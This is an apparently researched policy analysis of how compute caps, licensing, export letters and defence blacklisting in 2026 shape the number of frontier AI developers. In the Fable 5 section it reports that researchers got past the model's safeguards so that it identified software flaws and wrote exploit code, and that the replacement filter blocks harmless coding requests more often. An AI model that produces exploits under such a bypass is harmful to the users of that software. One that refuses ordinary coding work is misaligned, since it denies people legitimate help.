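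If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion now will cost $250 million in four years and about $60 million in eight. Perhaps a few dozen technology companies, start-ups and governments could pay $1 billion, while hundreds of organisations could pay $60 million. Besides the final run, a developer must pay for staff and experiments.

Access to chips matters as much as money. China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for nearly seven simultaneous 100-day training runs at the cap, or about three if half of the chips did other work. The Gulf companies G42 and Humain could each finish a run at the cap in about seven months if they used all the chips the US has allowed them to buy, but they would have far too few chips to keep up with an uncapped leader. A worldwide cap of 10^27 FLOP could therefore make room for developers outside the two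 blocs.

Followers might not take the opportunity. Investors fund them partly in the hope that they will overtake the leader. If a cap leaves many companies selling similar models, prices would probably fall, and some followers might decide that the training run was not worth paying for.

### What the leader keeps

A developer with better methods can train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. On that estimate, a developer whose methods are six months behind would need about 1.7 times as much compute (3^0.5) to match a competitor's model.

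In the example above, suppose that the leader is also six months ahead in methods. Before the cap, effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from larger runs and threefold from better methods. The leader has about 8.7 times as much effective compute as the follower (5 × 1.73), so the follower is about 9.6 months behind. Once both developers are at the cap, the leader has only 1.73 times as much, but effective compute grows only threefold a year, so the follower is six months behind.

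The cap therefore removes most of the gap in effective compute but little more than a third of the lag in months. That can still increase the number of frontier developers. If the frontier is defined as being within a limit of six to nine months of the leader, the cap brings the follower into it.

The lead in methods could also grow. A leader barred from training larger models can use its spare chips for experiments, and a follower with fewer chips can't run as many. The leader can also serve more customers, collect more data from them and give each model more time to reason. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody understands well how far extra compute can improve a model after its initial training, so a limit in FLOP may miss some of these gains.

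Some proposals deal with these advantages directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed AI scenarios, suggests that developers use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The rule would slow every developer down but would not make them equal, because a leader with five times as many chips as a follower could still use five times as many to improve its models.

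Another of the group's ideas would help followers more. It would let developers use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project expects that companies would then release models publicly before using them in their own research. A follower could buy access to the leader's model by the time the leader was allowed to use it for research, if the leader was willing to sell. The leader would lose its private head start in research automation, which may become its largest advantage as AI does more of the work. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would have a similar but weaker effect.

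### Low caps and exemptions

A cap well below the frontier would make the largest legal model very cheap to train, so even a newcomer could train one as large as Google's next model. At $2 per chip-hour, a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, which many universities and small companies could pay.

However, these developers would be equal only in their new models. MIRI's draft allows people to keep using existing AI, so companies that trained larger models before the agreement could continue to sell them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have the best models, and nobody else could legally match them by using as much training compute. Unless governments also withdrew the older models, those few companies would remain at the frontier, with many equal developers below it. A cap above the current frontier avoids this problem because followers can eventually reach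 the leader's level.

Exempting one project from the cap would have the opposite effect on the number of developers. If an approved project trains with 10^28 FLOP while everyone else is limited to 10^25, it uses a thousand times as much compute as any competitor legally can. With methods improving threefold a year, the others would need more than six years to match that run under the cap, and by then the project would have advanced further. Competitors could not close the gap with more money or chips, because the cap would still limit the compute they could use for training.

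*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a similar arrangement. Countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips, and a joint project of the United States and its allies could carry out the frontier training runs. MIRI's draft exempts no such project at first, but it lists a globally monitored AI development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. A ban that applied equally to everyone could therefore still end with a single developer.

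### Verification and secret runs

Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and MIRI's verification plan is based on monitoring them. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Governments would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of this checking. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

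A low cap requires something like that limit, even though it looks extreme. A thousand H100s, which would fit in a small data centre, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The same chips would need almost 80 years to perform 10^27. A government that wanted to break the higher cap in secret would have to hide hundreds of thousands of chips and their power supply. The 16 chips that MIRI allows would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would pass 10^22, the lower limit above which a run needs approval, in less than three weeks, so some smaller violations would be hard to detect.

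Smuggling shows that hiding chips is possible. If the chips smuggled into China in 2024, going by the median estimate, were all H100s in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in seven months.

The AI Futures Project responds to this in AI 2040: Plan A, its scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The equipment to verify what these centres do would cost less than $10 billion at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new centre. A secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects.

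This reply is convincing only if the open projects keep advancing. According to a blog post by Buteau, Plan A slows them down but allows many companies and countries to get close to the frontier. Under MIRI's agreement, the open projects stop. A secret project would then need only to exceed a fixed ceiling, and it would have decades to do so. To stop such a project, MIRI relies on sanctions and, if those fail, on member states disrupting it by other means.

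### When better methods outrun the ceiling

Capabilities can keep rising under a fixed compute cap because training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a 10^24 FLOP training run a little over six years from now would match a 10^27 FLOP run today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

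Aguirre proposes lowering the cap as training methods improve. This works for a while, but a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by two-thirds each year would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about a week. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, which MIRI considers undesirable and perhaps impossible.

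MIRI would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how this could work between countries that don't trust each other to enforce the rules, but leaves open which research they should ban. This is a serious gap because much research improves both safety and capability.

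Research restrictions could make developers more equal. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would check that training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods. If governments published the list of approved methods, every developer could use the same ones, and the leader would lose most of its advantage in new runs.

### Who would agree to a cap

A cap in one country would have a different effect from a worldwide one. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American cap would let more American developers reach the same level, but Chinese developers could pass all of them. If the United States and China both stopped without global enforcement, MIRI expects a developer elsewhere to catch up within a couple of years.

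The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and less advanced methods to steal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Both arguments are stronger for a short delay than for a permanent cap. Amodei wants to keep export controls while slowing down at home. A slowdown would make it easier for Chinese developers to reach the frontier, but the controls would limit their supply of chips, so the number of Chinese frontier developers might not change much.

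Companies are unlikely to solve this themselves. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among American developers that they may soon need to slow down, but that none could risk doing so alone. Felstead (2026) warns that an agreement between them might also break antitrust law.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government supported a slowdown in September. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. China therefore has reason to distrust any cap combined with continued export controls, which is what Amodei prefers.

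Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do rather than by the compute used to train it, and it has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar renewed his call for a ban after Amodei's November essay, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports.

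Preparing for a cap has more support than imposing one. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI, and the Institute for Progress recommends using the talks to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI development. Governments could do this without agreeing on a cap, and it would let them introduce one faster if they later decided to.

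## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing gives officials more discretion than a compute cap, which sets the same limit for every developer. Officials can let one company train or release a model and refuse another. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that ruled out licensing for AI models. Ten days later, his administration used export law to force a company to take its newest model offline.

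### How different rules affect the count

Governments can ask for much less than a licence, and the effect on the number of developers depends on how much they ask for.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Main effect on the number |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government who it is and what it trains | Almost none |
| Reporting | Publish or file safety plans, test results and incidents | A small fixed cost |
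| Mandatory audit | Pay an outside body to check its safety work | A larger fixed cost and some delay |
| Approval before release | Wait for permission to offer a finished model | Delay, and lost revenue if the state refuses |
| Approval before training | Wait for permission to start a training run | Can keep a newcomer out completely |

A fixed cost weighs more on small developers. A start-up needs about as many people as Google to write a safety report, but it has far less money to pay them.

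The effect of delay is harder to estimate. At the frontier's recent pace, a developer that waits 30 days for approval falls a little over one point behind on Epoch's index, and one that waits 90 days falls about three and a half points behind. If every American developer waits equally long, the gaps between them stay the same, but Chinese developers gain that much time on all of them. A start-up with one product may run out of money while it waits, whereas Google can cover its expenses with advertising revenue.

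A developer that is refused permission to release a model can stay at the frontier for a time, because it can still use the model internally to build the next one. But it loses the revenue that would have paid for the next training run. If a government refuses permission to train, the developer cannot build the model or use it to develop a successor. No government requires approval before training today, though MIRI and ControlAI have both proposed it.

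### The June executive order

Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the order. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it could expose weaknesses in the software of banks, hospitals and governments, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve drugs before they are sold (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

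The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is much weaker. It requires agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The government helps to choose these partners, and the developer can wait longer before releasing the model to the public.

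The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber ability to decide which models the framework covers. Because the threshold doesn't depend on compute or revenue, the framework could cover a very capable model from a small developer. Developers can't look up the threshold, but they can ask the government whether their models qualify.

Agencies may not use this part of the order as authority to require licensing or approval. But the order does not change the powers they have under other laws, including export law.

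### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

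On the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the two models, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. An official told Axios that the administration had earlier asked the company to pause the release, without success, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

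Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such a letter doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Committee members asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler replied that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

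The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation on military-intelligence uses. Neither clearly applies, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and that export regulations exempt software already widely available. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that Lutnick stretched laws about transferring technology so that they cover merely using it.

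The government relaxed the restriction in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to expand the government's early access to future models.

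The flaw probably did not justify a shutdown. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the government took an American model off the market while a Chinese model that could identify the same flaws stayed available.

According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, which is language a licensing authority would use. Transformer argues that the administration had in effect created the worst kind of licensing system, one that had no agreed tests or thresholds and made its decision only after release. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the order a "standardless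 export letter".

Without standards, it is hard to rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security concerns or hostility to the company had driven the decision, as CyberScoop reports. He wants Congress to pass a law on testing and approving frontier models. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process that applies equally to every developer.

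### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the government also slowed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, this time with a request. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had raised concerns about the model, according to a report by The Information summarised in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and gave their names to the government.

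OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). In public, he called extensive safety testing a reasonable idea but objected to "the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step toward general availability within weeks (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026).

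The June order is less voluntary than its text suggests. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler made that connection in July, when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

Neither intervention changed the number of frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still among the leaders in late October. Critics argued that the Fable 5 shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). But 18 days of progress amounts to about 0.7 points on Epoch's index, and the best Chinese model was then eight points behind OpenAI's.

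The loss of customers' trust may matter more. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to prepare for similar controls on other frontier models. A foreign company that takes this advice has a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, since nobody else can switch off a copy it runs itself. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so repeated shutdowns could send customers to Chinese developers.

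### Whom the laws cover

The laws in Europe and the American states mostly require reporting, not approval, and they differ in how they treat newcomers.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need permission before release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

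California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. All of them must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts its main duties on companies above the same revenue threshold, and Illinois's SB 315 uses that threshold too.

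These thresholds matter because a company can have a lot of compute but little revenue. At $2 per H100-hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $140 million. A start-up with billions from investors and no product would be exempt from most of the state rules even if it trained a frontier model. It would have the same basic duties as Google under the European law long before it could train one.

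Congress may override the state laws. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and block state laws on model development for three years, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka.

### China's approval system

China in effect requires approval before release, though it officially calls the process registration. Under rules from August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion.

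The assessment mostly covers content. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

Approval was slow at first. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, when the regulator approved the first group of services. Approvals then sped up, and by the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

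Many of the AI services registered in China adapt another company's model, so the country has fewer frontier developers than registered services. But requiring approval before release has clearly not reduced China to a few developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all grew while this requirement was in force, and four Chinese companies were within twelve months of the frontier in June 2026. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train and test a model without registering it.

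The system may even help Chinese developers. A company that builds a public service on someone else's base model must use a registered model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so the rule leaves the market to domestic companies.

China's experience is less useful for predicting what an American licence would do. Chinese regulators test whether a model follows content rules, and many companies can learn to pass that test. A test for dangerous cyber ability would get harder to pass as models improved, and the strongest developers would face that difficulty first.

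### Does licensing protect incumbents?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics of AI licensing think the same would happen with frontier AI. In late 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed that Biden administration officials had told him the government would allow only two or three large AI companies, working closely with the state, and that he should not fund AI start-ups.

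Former officials dispute Andreessen's account. He invests in AI start-ups and campaigned against Biden's policies, so he is not a neutral witness. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but not to get a licence. The order does not show what officials said in private, but a plan to permit only two or three companies would have needed far stronger powers.

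Other markets provide better evidence that compliance costs can deter entry. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store before and after the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. It found that the law led about a third of apps to leave the store and halved the entry of new apps. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors a week after the law took effect. They mostly dropped small vendors, so the vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated.

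The first result doesn't transfer well to frontier AI. One person can build an app for almost nothing, unlike a frontier model, so even a small legal cost can make the app unprofitable. The second result may transfer better. Customers who worry about breaking a rule tend to choose a large supplier, and a government that picks a new model's first customers could easily strengthen that preference.

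AI companies' lobbying partly fits the critics' theory. In 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable models. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In 2026 OpenAI supported a draft of the June order with a 90-day review, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies trailed the leaders, lobbied Trump against it, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). Companies wanted a 14-day review, and the final order allows up to 30 days. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

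A leading developer would behave like this whether it wanted to keep others out, worried about safety, or expected regulation anyway. The leaders are also the first to build models that officials consider dangerous, so they face review first. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to hold models back, while their smaller competitors did not.

Supporters of regulation reply that compliance costs very little next to training. Suppose that a developer employs 40 people on compliance at $400,000 each and pays $4 million for outside tests, a total of $20 million a year. A training run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion on H100s. The ratio is:

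$20 million / $1.4 billion ≈ 1.4 percent

If newer chips cut the cost of the training run to $500 million, compliance would still cost only 4 percent as much as the run. The staffing figures are assumptions, but even five times the compliance cost would probably not stop a company that could afford the training.

The same $20 million would exceed the cost of a training run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Most newcomers train smaller models before they attempt a frontier one, so an expensive requirement at that threshold could stop them early. A revenue threshold of $500 million avoids most of this problem, and a start-up that grows past it can usually pay.

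Exempting developers from paperwork does not protect them from delay or refusal, which could affect the number of developers much more than paperwork does. A lead at the frontier now lasts about three months at most, so a company that had to wait 30 days while its rivals did not could lose a third of its lead. A refusal could cost it the whole return on a billion-dollar training run. Even if a newcomer's compliance costs were small, investors would hesitate to fund it if officials could refuse its model without giving reasons. Published tests and fixed deadlines would reduce this risk, but the government used neither when it restricted Fable 5.

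## Defence contracts, blacklisting and official favour

A government can also favour or punish developers through what it buys. It can pay a developer, clear the developer to handle classified information, or bar government contractors from using the developer's products. Between 2025 and 2026 the US government did all three to Anthropic.

### Contracts and clearances

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling around the same time, so the awards did not favour any of the four over the others.

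The money is small next to what these companies earn. Anthropic's annual run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion in May:

$200 million / $14 billion ≈ 1.4 percent

$200 million / $47 billion ≈ 0.4 percent

Even these percentages are too high, because the contract covers two years. Spread evenly, it would bring in at most $100 million a year, or 0.7 percent of the February run rate and 0.2 percent of May's. At $2 per H100-hour, the full $200 million would buy a training run of about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a seventh the size of a 10^27 FLOP run. The money would matter more to a start-up with little revenue than it does to Anthropic, but it would not be enough to get the start-up to the frontier.

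A developer also needs a security clearance to do classified work. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A newcomer that waited as long would be at a disadvantage against companies that already had clearances. But it could sell through a cleared partner in the meantime, and it would not need a clearance to train models or sell them to other customers.

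### How the dispute began

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Anthropic's Claude models on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible.

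In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule by requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow any lawful use. A developer that wanted to keep its own limits on use could no longer sell to the military.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to serve national defence. The threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential.

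Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, which The Information published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater".

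Several agencies stopped using Claude within days. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the ban.

But officials did not behave as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

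### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
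| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Status in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already suspended the measures before her on 26 March. In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Section 3252 deals with covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. However, Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, so it can still choose other suppliers.

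The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's argument under FASCSA. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might fail when needed, because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into its models, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

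By the time of these rulings, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already running on military systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit thought it sufficient that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. Lin gave more weight to the fact that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Testing reduces the risk, but no test can cover every situation a model might meet in a war.

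The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to any developer, because they all train and update their own models. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government could now use FASCSA against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. CCIA, a technology industry trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

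On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

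### What the ban cost Anthropic

The surviving designation is fairly narrow. Contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. A company that writes military software with Claude might have to switch to another model for that contract. It is less clear whether it could still use Claude for its payroll. Some contractors will probably drop Claude altogether to avoid the question, as websites dropped small vendors after the GDPR.

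Anthropic's run rate more than tripled between February and May, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the blacklisting did no harm. When the government made a similar argument in California, Lin gave it little weight because most of the growth it cited came after she had suspended the measures.

Her objection is convincing for the broad ban, which was in effect for only 27 days, but weaker for the FASCSA designation. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, partly because it saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", so the designation stayed in force while Anthropic's revenue tripled. Anthropic might have grown even faster without it, but a leading developer can keep growing under such a designation.

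The full set of measures would have cost more. Anthropic estimated that they would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had a reason to estimate high, though the government offered no evidence against the estimate. A loss of $3 billion, for example, the price of two training runs of 10^27 FLOP on H100s, would have hurt Anthropic in February, when it equalled 21 percent of the company's revenue run rate. By May, it would have equalled only 6 percent.

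A smaller developer could be in more danger. If it earned most of its revenue from defence contractors, even the narrow designation could bankrupt it. Investors also contacted Anthropic with concerns about the ban, and a start-up that has to raise money every year could fail if such concerns stopped investors from funding it.

### A long list of champions

The Commerce Department was preparing to promote Anthropic while the Pentagon was excluding it. On 15 November the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'* says Reuters could not immediately verify the report. *特朗普政府擬選逾 20 間 AI「國家冠軍」 NVIDIA、OpenAI 入圍助拓海外市場* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk,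 reports that the government had not confirmed the names two days later.

The list belongs to the American AI Exports Program, which helps groups of companies sell complete AI systems abroad. A typical package contains chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), the winners get priority in export-licence reviews, better access to federal credit and help from American diplomats. None of this guarantees a licence, a loan or a sale. The department had received 78 proposals by July. The Commerce Secretary chooses among them after consulting several other officials, including Hegseth.

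A list this long does little to favour one leading developer over another. OpenAI and Anthropic would receive the same benefits, and most of the other companies named so far sell chips or cloud services. The early reports don't mention Google, Meta or xAI, but they name only five of the companies. If the final list left out one of the leaders, that company would find it harder to sell abroad.

The program could still give its members an advantage over other companies. Priority in licence reviews matters more now that the November chip rule requires licences for more countries. A new American developer without partners in chips and data centres would struggle to join a group that offers a complete package. Chinese developers could also lose foreign customers, since Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* describes winning those customers as the program's main aim.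 None of these changes in market share would by itself remove a company from the frontier.

### A ban that reached the cloud

Only a ban that cut off a developer's compute could remove it from the frontier. Contracts, clearances and the designation still in force mostly move customers between companies.

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February came close to such a ban. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military and computing power to Anthropic. Taken literally, "any commercial activity" would have forced each of them to choose between the military and Anthropic. The ban would also have covered any chip supplier with military business.

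Under the formula e × c ≥ T, a developer that lost 90 percent of its compute c would need ten times as much capability from each remaining chip to keep e × c the same. It would also lose revenue immediately, because it needs the same data centres to serve its customers. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could still sell its older models and train new ones, but it could have done little of either without a cloud provider.

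A blacklisted American developer would have few alternative suppliers. Zhipu stayed close to the frontier after the United States put it on the Entity List, partly because it could use Chinese suppliers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that frontier developers in the United States depend on a handful of large cloud companies for both training and deployment. Smaller cloud companies could replace some of the lost compute, but they also buy most of their chips from Nvidia.

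The government conceded in California that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, and the D.C. Circuit's decision does not reinstate it. Congress could pass a law authorising such a ban. Even without such a law, the Pentagon might pressure suppliers, because it has broad freedom to choose its contractors. Lin noted that it could enforce the ban by quietly declining to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it. Her injunction forbids this in Anthropic's case, but it would be hard to prove why a company failed to win a contract.

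Cloud companies might refuse to drop Anthropic, even at the risk of losing Pentagon work. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share, is worth at most $9 billion. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft alone. On those figures, Microsoft would lose more by dropping Anthropic than by giving up its share of the contract. But Microsoft also sells the government a lot of other software, so the threat would still be serious.

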